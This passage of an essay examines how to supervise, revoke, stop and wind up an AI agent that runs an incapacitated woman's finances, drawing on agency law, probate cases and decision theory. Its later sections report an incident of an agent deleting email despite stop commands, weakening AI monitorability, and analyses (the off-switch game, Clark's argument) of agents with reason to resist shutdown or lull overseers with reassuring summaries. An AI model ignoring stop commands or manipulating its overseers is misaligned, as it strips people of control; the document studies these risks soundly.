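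Erickson's rationale is weaker when the principal is in a coma, because the principal is no longer talking to the system. Benthall and Shekman's reasons are stronger, since she is more vulnerable and can no longer add to her instructions. Disclosure also loses its value if it goes only to her, so Mrs Hale's provider would have to disclose any commission to Ruth and the reviewer, or stop taking it.

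The provider's incentives would remain a problem. Erickson notes that acting in users' interests can reduce engagement, at least in the short term. A provider that supervised Mrs Hale's agent would also lose a subscription if it recommended switching the agent off, and would risk a claim if it reported a serious error. The provider should therefore supply the evidence and leave the judgment to someone else.

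The evidence needs protection too. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that the party whose behavior is in question usually writes, stores and displays the log. In their design, each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier entries, so if someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. The customer can download the records and verify them without the vendor's systems. An operator with full access could still rewrite the whole history and sign it again, but anyone with an earlier download could detect the change. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that is piloting this system, and they describe its design without measuring how well it works. Mrs Hale's reviewer can get much of the benefit by downloading the log every month and comparing it with statements sent directly by the bank.

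### Choosing a supervisor

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Know Mrs Hale well, but may not understand the firm or the software | Weak if they expect to inherit or are close to Ruth | Strong reason to catch overspending, less reason to catch neglect |
| Paid fiduciary | Understands accounts, but knows little about her | Good if Ruth cannot dismiss it | Fees and reputation, with liability for careless work |
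| Provider | Sees the AI agent's activity and any change of model | Poor, because it would be judging its own product | Keeping the subscription and avoiding blame |
| Public body | Can obtain bank records, but may know nothing until someone complains | Strong | No profit from the outcome, but many other cases |
| Another AI system | Can read every recorded action | Weak if it shares a model or provider with the AI agent | Penalties do not deter it, and its provider has interests of its own |

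Relatives' biases can be useful if Mrs Hale knows what they are. A nephew who expects to inherit will notice if the AI agent overpays for paper. He will be slower to object if it hires too few nurses, because he may inherit the money it saves. The clinic has the opposite bias and would report a missed gift within days. Neither should be the supervisor, but the reviewer should ask both what they have noticed.

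Another AI system could read all of the agent's actions, which no person has time to do. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one advanced AI agent typically monitors another's actions and written reasoning. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same UK government institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An AI monitor may also be too lenient, as the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop was. The reviewer can use a monitor from a different provider to flag suspicious payments, but should not treat an unflagged payment as approved.

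The best main supervisor for Mrs Hale's AI agent is a paid one, such as an outside accountant or a bank's trust department. She should name the supervisor in her power of attorney, give it the power to stop the agent, set aside money for its fees, and let her lawyer, but not Ruth, replace it. The public authorities and the courts are independent but slow, so they are better kept for disputes. Someone with much less than $4 million might not be able to afford a paid supervisor, and might have to rely on a friend who has no stake in the estate and can read a bank statement.

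### How many actions to check

Suppose the AI agent takes 3,000 actions in a quarter and 1 percent of them are wrong. If the reviewer checks *n* actions at random, the chance that all of them are correct is about 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 39 percent for 50 checks and 95 percent for 300.

| Actions checked | If 0.1% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
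|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the agent makes few. Even if nearly 6 percent of its actions were wrong, a reviewer who checked 50 at random would find no errors about one time in twenty. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If 1 percent of actions were wrong, a reviewer who recognized only half of the errors would have about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one in 300 checks, rather than 95 percent.

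Sampling is good for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, but bad for catching a particular mistake. Suppose that one of the 30 wrong actions cancels the printing firm's fire insurance. A sample of 300 out of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong action, but only a 10 percent chance of including the cancellation.

Whether to check an action individually depends on how much harm the check could prevent. If a check costs $10 and 1 percent of actions are wrong, it pays for itself when an error would do more than $1,000 of harm, because 1 percent of $1,000 is $10. The harm can differ greatly from the amount of the payment. Overpaying the usual paper supplier by $3,000 may cost almost nothing if the supplier deducts it from the next invoice, while canceling a $300 insurance policy could leave the firm unable to afford a new building if its current one is destroyed.

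A check a month later is soon enough to recover the overpayment, but too late to insure a building that has burned down. Ruth should therefore approve every large or irreversible action before the AI agent takes it. The mandate already requires the agent to send her some actions for approval, and it should also list canceling insurance and deleting records. The reviewer can later confirm that she approved them.

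If 60 of the 3,000 actions are large or irreversible, the reviewer checks all 60 and a random 300 of the other 2,940. At $10 each, the 360 checks cost $3,600 a quarter, compared with $30,000 for checking everything. Each random check is unlikely to prevent much loss, but the sample is worth the money because it can expose a habit, such as paying invoices without checking the hours, before the AI agent has repeated it for years.

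The reviewer should draw the sample after the quarter ends, so that neither Ruth nor the AI agent knows which actions it will include. For payments, the bank's list is a better starting point than the agent's log, which might omit some. The reviewer can also give some of the same cases to the frozen copy for comparison. To catch omissions, the reviewer also needs a list of things that should have happened, such as wages, insurance premiums and press repairs. If three of the errors involve invoices from the same nursing agency, the reviewer should check all of that agency's invoices.

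## Revoking the authority and returning control

Suppose five months after her stroke, Mrs Hale can read a balance sheet again and wants to take charge of her affairs, but Ruth thinks it is too soon. Mrs Hale has to revoke the authority under which the AI agent acts and also stop the software. The people who can do one often can't do the other.

### Who may revoke

While Mrs Hale has capacity, she has the first claim. Under section 3.10 of the *Restatement*, which Open Casebook reproduces, a principal can end an agent's authority by telling the agent, even if she once agreed not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Mrs Hale's agent in law is Ruth, so if Mrs Hale types "stop" into the app, the software may halt, but Ruth's authority continues until Ruth has notice. Powers given as security are an exception. If a lender holds a power to sell one of the firm's presses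 when a loan goes unpaid, Mrs Hale normally can't withdraw that power.

Signing a new power of attorney may not be enough either. Under the Virginia Code, a new power revokes an earlier one only if it includes a clause revoking it. If Mrs Hale appointed Daniel and left out the clause, he and Ruth would both hold valid powers, and each could run an AI agent that paid the same bills.

Law Journals summarizes an English case on how much mental capacity a person needs to revoke a power of attorney. In April 2014 SED, a woman with bipolar disorder, gave her mother and two daughters a lasting power of attorney. According to Kings Chambers' *Francesca P Gardner in the first post Mental Capacity Act 2005 case*, she wanted them to protect her property during hypomanic phases, when her illness impaired her judgment. In September 2015 she signed a deed revoking the power. Her family believed she was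 in a hypomanic phase at the time.

The court held that a person revoking a power of attorney must understand who the attorneys are, what authority they have, why revoking it is necessary or expedient, and the likely consequences. The person must also be able to weigh their original reasons for appointing the attorneys. A psychiatrist found that SED could understand and remember the information but could not weigh it, so her revocation failed. The judge still ended the power, because leaving SED's daughters in charge of her money would have wrecked their relationship with her. A professional deputy took over, which SED had said she preferred.

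SED's wishes therefore influenced the result even though her deed had no legal force. An AI agent can make a similar distinction. If Mrs Hale is confused and keeps telling the agent to stop, it should pause everything except care and wages and ask someone to visit her. Pausing because of a confused message delays her affairs by a few days, but paying a stranger because of one could cost thousands of dollars.

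If Mrs Hale can't revoke Ruth's authority, a court can. Under the uniform Act, a court-appointed guardian can demand accounts from Ruth but can't dismiss her. Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021) explains that Ruth's authority continues unless the court limits, suspends or ends it, whereas an earlier model law let the guardian revoke the power as the principal could have. Michigan Legislature's *Nomination of conservator or guardian* (2023) follows the newer rule, while the New Hampshire General Court's statute seems to keep something closer to the old one. The newer rule is safer for Mrs Hale because a relative can't dismiss Ruth just by becoming guardian.

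Public bodies also tend to need a judge to revoke a power. *Public Guardian v DH* (Lush, 2014) dealt with an application by England's Public Guardian to revoke one. In another English case, reproduced on BAILII, the judge raised revocation without being asked. Courts can also take smaller steps. New Law Journal's *Mental health* (2016) reports a case in which the court suspended the attorneys while a specialist assessed whether the donor could revoke the power herself. In Law Journals' *Re RM* (2016), the argument for removing only one attorney was that ending the whole power would be "too violent a reaction to the circumstances."

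The table lists the people who might step in, in the order that Mrs Hale's mandate should rank them if they disagree.

| Who | Ruth's legal authority | The AI agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| A court | Can limit, suspend or end it | Can order Ruth, the bank or the provider to cut it off |
| Mrs Hale, with capacity | Can end it by telling Ruth | Can end it by telling the bank and the provider |
| Ruth | Can resign | Can end it at any time, because the AI agent is her tool |
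| A guardian | Usually has to ask the court | Usually has to ask Ruth or the court |
| The outside accountant | No power over it | Can pause it, if the mandate allows |
| A public body | Usually has to ask the court | Usually has to ask the court |
| The provider | No power over it | Can close the account, under its terms of service |

The provider can act fastest, but it comes last because it knows least about Mrs Hale. It should act on security faults and leave family disputes to the others.

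### When others dispute the recovery

The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution has a procedure for a president who claims to have recovered when others disagree. Section 3 covers the easy case, in which presidents both hand over power and take it back in writing. Murrill notes in *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 6* that a few presidents have used it while under sedation, as in 2002 for a routine colonoscopy. Because taking power back is so simple, a president risks little by handing it over for an afternoon.

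Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment covers a president who has not agreed to step aside. According to Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 214*, the vice president can act with a majority of the cabinet, or of another body that Congress chooses. When they declare in writing that the president is unable to serve, the vice president immediately becomes acting president. The president can resume office by declaring that no inability exists, unless the vice president and a majority of that group object within four days. If they object, Congress has 21 days to decide, and must meet within 48 hours if it is not in session. Keeping the president out requires a two-thirds vote of both houses. Otherwise, "the President shall resume the powers and duties of his office," according to the text in Justia's *Twenty-Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution*.

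This default favors the president in the final decision. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to restore the president, who also returns if Congress fails to vote in time. Until then, the procedure favors the vice president, who stays in charge for up to 27 days if Congress has to reassemble. (Including the first four days is the usual reading, though the text isn't explicit.) Voters chose the president, and the vice president gains from objecting, so it makes sense to require wide agreement before a temporary replacement becomes a lasting one. The Regency Act gives a king no such advantage, since he stays out of power until three people sign.

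Mrs Hale could adapt the procedure for her AI agent. She would tell her lawyer in writing that she has recovered, and three of her five witnesses could object within four days. Over the next 21 days a doctor would examine her. The bank would then give her back control of the agent unless four of the five witnesses signed a declaration that she was still incapable.

If the witnesses are as accurate and independent as in the earlier illustration, requiring four of five to find Mrs Hale incapable would wrongly exclude her in about one in 33,000 disputes when she has recovered, compared with one in 860 if three were enough. But it would return control to her in about 8 percent of disputes when she is still incapable, compared with 1 percent. That error rate is acceptable for routine payments because they are capped. A sale of the firm should still need a doctor's confirmation that she can make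 that decision.

The clause could govern only the software. Mrs Hale's power to revoke Ruth's authority depends on whether she has capacity, not on whether the witnesses object. Only a court could settle whether she has capacity, but the clause would give the bank something definite to do while the family argued.

Returning control is also easier if nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime. Suesspicious Minds' *Incapacity of the Monarch (but really about Lasting Power of Attorney)* describes a wealthy man in his seventies who wanted attorneys to manage his affairs if he lost capacity, but not to make decisions he might regret if the loss proved temporary. Mrs Hale could likewise forbid any sale of the firm in the first six months of her incapacity, though she might then lose a good offer.

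### Revocation as a way to take over

Anyone who can revoke an authority may be able to use revocation to seize it. A nephew could persuade a confused Mrs Hale to sign one document dismissing Ruth and another appointing him. SED's case shows that officials can act on a revocation before anyone tests the signer's capacity, though it did not involve a takeover. A solicitor who had never acted for SED prepared the deed, and the Office of the Public Guardian cancelled the registration before her daughters went to court.

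Companies can use the power to stop an AI agent as leverage, which is one reason Zhang and Xu would not let platforms alone decide whether to block one. For example, Mrs Hale's bank might block her AI agent to prevent fraud or to sell Ruth the bank's own assistant, and an outsider could not tell which from the refusal.

Letting more people stop the AI agent reduces the risk that everyone misses a real emergency, but increases the risk that someone stops the agent without good reason. Suppose that each person with a stop button has a 30 percent chance of missing a real emergency and a 2 percent chance each year of stopping the agent without good reason. With five people who act independently, the chance that all of them miss the emergency falls to about 0.2 percent, but the chance of at least one unjustified stop in a year rises to almost 10 percent.

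A capable AI agent might also find it easier to manage a few overseers than many. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent whose goal is to promote the total welfare of a population. If it serves 100 people equally and only one of them can stop it, making that person's life worthless would reduce the total by only about 1 percent. A benevolent goal therefore gives the overseer little protection. The argument assumes, among other things, that the harm falls only on the overseer and that the agent sees no value in being open to correction. It is theoretical and doesn't show that any existing AI agent reasons this way.

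Mrs Hale can make the choice less painful by separating the power to stop from the power to take over. Ruth, Daniel, the accountant, the lawyer and the production manager could each pause the AI agent, but nobody would gain control by doing so. A pause would end after seven days unless the accountant or a court extended it, and anyone who wanted a second one within a month would need a cosigner. During a pause, the bank would pay the nurses under its own standing orders, up to a set amount, so that nobody could use a pause to threaten Mrs Hale's care. The payroll service would pay the wages.

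### Why revoking is not stopping

A principal can revoke an agent's authority and still have to pay for what the agent does next. Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, gives the example of a collector who tells an auctioneer that a friend will bid up to £75 for a table on his behalf. The day before the sale, the collector tells the friend not to bid but doesn't tell the auctioneer. The friend buys the table for £40 anyway, and the collector has to pay.

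The friend no longer had authority but could still bind the collector, because the auctioneer had no reason to think anything had changed. Under section 3.11 of the *Restatement*, this power, called apparent authority, can outlast the agent's real authority. It ends when outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorized.

*Drew v Nunn* (1879) applied a similar idea to an absent principal. Mr Nunn had led a trader to believe that his wife could order goods on his credit. He then became insane, and while he was in a mental home she ordered boots and shoes without paying for them. When he recovered, the trader sued him and won. According to *Notes and News*, which reported a butcher's similar claim against him, Nunn found that his wife had run up debts of about £2,700.

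The three appeal judges agreed that Nunn had to pay, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Brett thought insanity had ended the wife's authority, but that when one of two innocent people has to bear a loss, it should be the one who vouched for her. Lord Justice Cotton thought Nunn was liable until the trader had notice of his condition, whether or not her authority had ended. Lord Justice Bramwell thought her authority had not ended, because there was no evidence that Nunn's insanity amounted to dementia.

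In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), the agents bore the loss instead. A firm of solicitors kept defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane, and the court made them pay the other side's costs. Higgins concluded that the law was unsettled. The Virginia statute is clearer and more favorable to agents. If Ruth or a supplier acts in good faith without actually knowing that the power has ended, the transaction generally binds Mrs Hale.

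If the AI agent has ordered paper from the same merchant for five months, Mrs Hale has to tell the merchant, as well as Ruth, that the arrangement is over. She should keep a list of everyone who deals with the AI agent, and her lawyer should send the notices. The AI agent should not send them, because a fault that kept it running could also stop the notices from going out.

The software can also keep running after everyone has received notice. In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an AI agent connected to a user's inbox tried to delete email even though the user had told it to ask for approval first. It continued despite repeated commands to stop, and the user reportedly had to end the program on the computer running it. The user, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, said the agent had lost the instruction when its software condensed earlier messages,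 the same failure that Chen later produced experimentally. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Both entries rely on the user's account.

A stop command typed into a chat is one more message for the model to process, and the model can mishandle it. Ending the program doesn't depend on how the model responds, but Mrs Hale's AI agent runs on the provider's servers, so Ruth can't end the program herself. The agent may also have created sub-agents, such as the program that sorts invoices, which may keep working after the main agent stops. Ruth needs a way to cut off all of them at the places where they spend money.

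### Credentials that die together

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) sets out a detailed proposal for doing this, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The architecture would register each AI agent and link it to a person or company responsible for it. Software checkpoints at the agent and at the companies it deals with would verify that each action was within the agent's legal authority before it went through.

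If Mrs Hale revokes an AI agent's authority in this system, the central service that tracks the agent's legal status sends the revocation to the agent's own checkpoint, which refuses all further actions. As in the AgentCap scheme, the revocation also disables every credential derived from the agent's, including the invoice program's. The central service also notifies the checkpoints at the bank and the paper merchant, which then refuse the revoked credential.

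A company that misses the revocation message can accept the credential only until it expires. The system records when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so a court could see how long the gap lasted. If a complete stop would do too much damage, the system can narrow the agent's permissions instead.

Under the proposal, a contract between Mrs Hale and the merchant could state that a recorded revocation counts as notice, which would make it hard for the merchant to claim apparent authority afterwards. Future legislation would determine whether the record also counts as notice to companies without such a contract.

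Nobody has tested the architecture in the field. The proposal reports that simulations are under way but gives no results, and it leaves a full account of possible attacks for later. The architecture also can't shut down a program that runs outside it. A copy of Mrs Hale's AI agent on someone else's computer would hold no valid credential, but it could still deal with any merchant that didn't check for one.

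Expiry limits losses even without the rest of the system. Suppose Ruth revokes the AI agent's authority but the message never reaches the bank, and the only other limit is the $5,000 daily cap. A credential with 30 days left exposes up to $150,000, while one that expires at the end of the day exposes at most $5,000. Mrs Hale's monthly cap would lower the 30-day figure to $40,000, or $80,000 if the 30 days fall in two calendar months.

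Short-lived credentials need frequent renewal, and each renewal can fail. If one renewal in 500 failed, a daily credential would fail about once every 16 months and a monthly one about once every 42 years. With the nurses and the wages on separate arrangements, a failure would only delay a few bills, so a daily credential is the better choice. The bank could renew it automatically each morning unless somebody had paused the AI agent or the mandate had expired.

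### The off-switch game

Credentials limit an AI agent from the outside, but designers can also try to build an agent that has its own reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would have such a reason.

In their model, the robot is considering an act whose value to a human, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Acting at once is worth the average of U, written E[U], and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the act only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is the average of U with every bad outcome replaced by 0. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two choices:

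Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's gain from waiting for the human's decision is never negative, and it is positive whenever the act could turn out either good or bad, because the decision contains information the robot lacks.

Suppose Mrs Hale's AI agent is considering a paper contract that has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability of −12. Signing at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If she is available to stop a bad contract, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the incentive to wait is 4.8.

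Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that someone is there to answer. To extend the game to cases where the principal may be absent, let q be the probability that someone answers correctly, and suppose that the AI agent drops the contract if nobody answers. Waiting is then worth 6q, and the incentive to wait is 6q − 1.2. This incentive is negative when q is below 0.2, so an AI agent that simply maximized expected value would sign without asking.

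| Situation | Chance of a correct answer (q) | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hale is well | 0.95 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| She is traveling | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| She is in a coma, and Ruth answers for her | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| She is in a coma, and nobody answers for her | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |

The incentive therefore disappears when it matters most. Naming Ruth restores it, but only while the AI agent expects her to answer.

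Confidence also weakens the incentive to wait. If the AI agent were 99 percent sure that the contract was good, signing would be worth 9.78 and waiting 9.9q, where q is the chance of a correct answer, so it would wait only if q was above about 98.8 percent. Letting the AI agent go ahead whenever nobody answered would solve this problem, because waiting would then never be worth less than signing at once, apart from the delay. But an AI agent with no supervisor would then carry out everything it proposed.

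A person who answers wrongly also reduces the incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much the human's chance of allowing an act rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait if the human is more likely to allow better acts. The robot has more reason not to wait the stronger its opinion about the act and the more often the human overrides it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

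Mrs Hale with dementia might be in the toddler's position. But an AI agent that judged her competence for itself could ignore her after she had recovered, or ignore Ruth because it disagreed with her. It might also think it didn't need to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, study those sources, and then decide. Mrs Hale's AI agent has another source of information, because it can study years of her email.

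Clark describes an agent that is sure of its goal and gives no value to correction. Whatever the goal is, such an agent has a reason to make an override less likely, and it could do so without hurting anyone. For example, Mrs Hale's AI agent could send Ruth such reassuring summaries that she never thought of pausing it. Clark accepts that under the conditions of the off-switch game, agents uncertain about their goals can have a reason to defer, and that nobody has settled how common the other kind is. The agent that kept deleting email seems to have lost an instruction, which is a more ordinary failure than calculated resistance.

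Some researchers have looked for other ways to make an agent defer to people. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent learns through rewards when to act and when to ask, instead of deferring because it is unsure what the human wants. This could work well while people are available to answer, but an agent that learned from attentive supervisors might behave differently when nobody replies. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for a solution: people can safely turn the agent off, it neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and it otherwise keeps working effectively.

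Incentives have one advantage over rules, because an agent with a reason to seek correction may ask for it in situations that no rule covers. But incentives alone are a poor basis for deference to an absent principal, because they depend on the agent's own estimates of how likely people are to answer and how good their judgment is. Developers should instead train the AI agent to accept a stop from anyone Mrs Hale has named, regardless of those estimates, and the bank should enforce the stop in case the training fails. Some mistaken stops will succeed, but because the nurses and the wages are paid separately, the usual result will be a late delivery of paper.

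## Stopping, transferring or continuing the agent after the principal dies

Suppose Mrs Hale dies at home on the evening of March 14. By six the next morning, nobody has told Ruth or the bank, so the AI agent makes the $2,500 payment to the clinic that her mandate schedules for the 15th.

Ruth's authority ended when her aunt died, and so did the authority of the AI agent, which is Ruth's tool. Under the Code of Virginia's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, a power of attorney ends when the principal dies, even if it is durable.

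The clinic can probably still keep the money. The Virginia statute protects anyone who acts in good faith without actually knowing of the death, as it does when a power is revoked. Their acts bind the principal's successors, the people who take over her property. The Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice* has the same rule for a durable power after the principal's death.

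These rules are harder to apply when software receives the news first. Suppose the night nurse emails at 3 a.m. to report the death. The AI agent reads the email at once and pays the clinic at six, while Ruth sleeps until seven. Neither statute settles whether Ruth "actually knows" what her software has read. If courts considered only what Ruth herself knew, she would be safer with an AI agent that was slow to tell her. Arizona also lets an agent swear that they didn't know of the death, which, according to FindLaw, creates a presumption that others can rebut. The AI agent's log would be useful for rebutting it, since it records when the email arrived and when Ruth got an alert.

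Mrs Hale can reduce the problem with a death clause in her mandate. If the AI agent receives a report of her death, it should alert Ruth and the lawyer, and pay only for care until one of them has checked the report. Her nurses will then still be paid if the report is false, and another day's nursing costs the estate little if it is true. Once Ruth or the lawyer confirms the death, the agent should order nothing more.

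### Orders in progress

*In re Estate of Eugene T. Capuzzi* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2004) concerned a principal who died after his agent ordered a transfer of shares but before it was completed. Capuzzi owned shares in a partnership that owned a horse-racing track, and his will divided them equally among his three children. A few days before he died, he told his son Michael, who held his durable power of attorney, to transfer the shares to Michael and his brother, which would leave their sister, Christina, with none.

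Michael gave the partnership the order on August 10 and 11, 1998, and his father died on the 14th. Five days later the partnership replied that the death had revoked Michael's authority, so it could not complete the transfer. Christina asked the probate court to return the shares to the estate. The brothers won in that court, lost on appeal, and won again in the Supreme Court.

The court held that a principal's death does not undo what an agent has finished. If the only remaining step is someone else's, that person must still take it. But an agent who has not finished a transaction must stop, whatever the principal wanted, and a transaction is unfinished if even a form is missing. Three of the seven justices agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone too far, because a business is entitled to check an agent's authority before following the agent's instructions. They relied on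 uncontested evidence that this partnership normally transferred shares after a letter or a phone call.

If Mrs Hale's AI agent had sent a complete payment order on March 13 and the bank was merely slow, the clinic should get its money. If the bank was waiting for Ruth's confirmation, the order would lapse.

The outcome is less clear if the AI agent had queued ten years of clinic payments at the bank. Each order would be literally complete, so the clinic could cite *Capuzzi* to claim them all. But the court in that case was protecting one transfer from another party's delay. Ten years of queued payments would work like a will without the formalities a will requires, so a court would have good reason to refuse them.

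### Wills and trusts

Anyone who acts for Mrs Hale's estate needs authority from a new source. She can name an executor in her will, who gathers her property, pays her debts and distributes the rest. A court usually has to confirm the appointment, which may take weeks. If the printing firm is a company, it continues to exist after her death, and its officers can keep paying wages while the court decides. Mrs Hale should therefore make her production manager an officer while she is well.

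The executor could adopt the AI agent as a tool, with a new credential, because the agent already has the details of the suppliers and bills. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* goes further and considers a will that names an AI system, trained on the dead person's own data, as sole executor. The paper finds compelling arguments on both sides. It holds that the system should be judged on whether it is competent, consistent, hard to manipulate and faithful to the person's values, and that consciousness is irrelevant. Someone might still want a human to sign off and take responsibility. Mrs Hale's heirs have a strong reason to want this, since they could sue a human executor who lost their money.

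Mrs Hale wants to give the clinic money every year, but a will mostly distributes property once. She needs a trust, in which a trustee holds property and uses it as the trust's creator directed. The Code of Virginia's *Creation, Validity, Modification, and Termination of Trust* normally requires a definite beneficiary, someone a court can identify now or later. That person can sue a trustee who ignores the terms.

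Charitable trusts don't need a definite beneficiary. Promoting health counts as a charitable purpose, so Mrs Hale could fund the clinic through a charitable trust. While she is alive she can enforce the trust in court herself, and after her death the state's attorney general can usually do so. If the fund could safely pay out 4 percent a year, it would need $1.5 million, more than a third of her investments, to produce $60,000 a year.

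Keeping a printing firm open is not a charitable purpose. Mrs Hale could name the twelve employees as beneficiaries, and any of them could then sue. She could instead create a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than a person. Virginia allows these for noncharitable aims, but nobody can enforce one for more than 21 years. Since the trust has no beneficiary to enforce it, Mrs Hale must appoint someone to do so in its terms, or a court must. A purpose trust might also pay to keep her AI agent running, with the same time limit and a human trustee in charge.

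### Limits on control by the dead

The rule against perpetuities, the traditional limit on private trusts, restricts how long the ownership of property can stay uncertain. At common law, a future interest was valid only if someone's right to it was sure to become definite, or "vest", within 21 years of the death of a person alive when the interest was created. If Mrs Hale left her shares in trust for "the first of my family to run the firm for ten years", the gift could fail, because that person might not be born for a century.

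Legislatures have greatly weakened this rule. Under the Code of Virginia's *Rule Against Perpetuities*, an interest can also be valid if it vests within 90 years. Since July 2024, the period for personal property in trusts has been 1,000 years. Shares count as personal property even if the company owns land, so a trust created in 2027 could leave ownership of the printing firm's shares unsettled until 3027. Minnesota extended its period from 90 to 500 years in 2025. Faegre Drinker's *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law* notes that most American states now allow trusts to control assets far into the future.

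Charitable trusts can last indefinitely. Eason (2010) quotes the legal scholar Rob Atkinson's justification, a bargain in which the donor gets perpetual control and society gets wealth devoted to public purposes. Donors therefore can't tie up money forever for reasons that matter only to them.

Courts can also change a trust's terms. In Virginia, a court can modify a trust if, because of circumstances its creator didn't anticipate, the change would further the trust's purposes. The court must follow the creator's probable intention as far as practicable. Under the doctrine of cy pres, a court can also redirect a charitable trust's money to a similar purpose. According to Eason, courts traditionally did this only if the donor's terms had become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the donor's charitable intentions were more general than specific. Virginia also allows redirection when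 the original purpose has become wasteful. A similar provision of the Code of Virginia covers restricted gifts that a charitable institution holds itself.

These powers might not help if a new owner of the clinic turned away patients who couldn't pay. The clinic would still exist and could still spend $60,000 on health care, so a trust "for the clinic" would not have become impossible to carry out. Mrs Hale should define the purpose as treating people who cannot pay, and name the clinic as the means. She could add that the money goes to Ruth if this fails, but in Virginia that clause would override the court's power to redirect the money only during the trust's first 21 years.

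Her heirs have some power too. A Virginia court can end a noncharitable trust if every beneficiary agrees and continuing it isn't necessary to achieve a material purpose of the trust. All these limits depend on a trustee who can be sued and will obey a court. None of them would stop an AI agent that kept paying the clinic from an account nobody was watching.

### Whether the dead have interests

If the firm closes three years after Mrs Hale's death, it is unclear whether anyone has wronged *her*. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought people could harm the dead. He distinguished a want being fulfilled, which happens when the desired thing comes about, from the satisfaction a person feels when they believe it has. Mrs Hale can no longer feel satisfied, but her wish that the firm survive can still be fulfilled or unfulfilled.

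Feinberg supported this with a case of libel. Suppose someone spreads lies about a man far from where he lives, and he never finds out. Feinberg thought the lies would harm him, because he has an interest in his reputation as well as in his feelings. If harm doesn't require his knowledge while he is alive, it is hard to see why it should after his death.

Ernest Partridge, another American philosopher, replied that an interest needs somebody with a stake in the outcome. *The interests of the dead* quotes him as writing that no later event can "alter a single instant" of a completed life. Partridge conceded that Feinberg had tied the two libel cases together, so he also denied that the lies harm the living man, provided they never affect his life. That conclusion is hard to accept, since most people would think the lies had harmed him.

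As Hauskeller (2017) explains, George Pitcher defended the idea of posthumous harm in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) by arguing that the person harmed is the one who used to be alive, not the corpse. On this view, the firm's closure makes it true that Mrs Hale was working for something that would fail when she worked to give the firm a future, but it doesn't change her past.

Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* tests this view on a woman whose business fails after her death. Pitcher defined harm roughly as an event contrary to a person's interests, and the article objects that, by this definition, a teacher who gives a fair but low grade harms the student. A better definition might avoid that result, but it would still have to explain when the woman suffers the harm, since she no longer exists when the business fails.

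Partridge still thought it wrong to ignore a will or slander the dead. People care about what happens after they die, and they can plan for it only if others keep their promises. Each generation therefore has a reason to maintain the practice it will later rely on. This account is more useful for Mrs Hale's executor because it also explains why the duty to follow a dead person's wishes has limits. Living people can trust a system that follows wills and lets courts revise outdated ones, without needing a guarantee that software will carry out every wish forever.

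Even if Feinberg and Pitcher are right, and Mrs Hale's interests give living people a reason to act, those interests would not restore the authority the AI agent lost when she died.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Old instructions also affect people who never agreed to them. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce without owning it. He concluded that the dead have no rights over land, and that heirs inherit because their society's law allows it.

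To work out how long one generation could bind the next, he used a French table of deaths to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, the people who had consented to a law or a public debt would no longer be a majority, so he concluded that every law and constitution should expire. (The same calculation would give a longer period today, because people live longer.) Jefferson applied the principle to land given in perpetuity to hospitals, so he would have objected to a perpetual trust for the clinic.

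Thomas Paine wrote in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament could bind posterity forever, but that an old law had the consent of the living if they were free to repeal it and chose not to. Jefferson had already argued in his letter that a power of repeal was not enough, because people cannot easily assemble and legislatures are captured by factions and corrupted by bribery. He therefore found a law with a time limit "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

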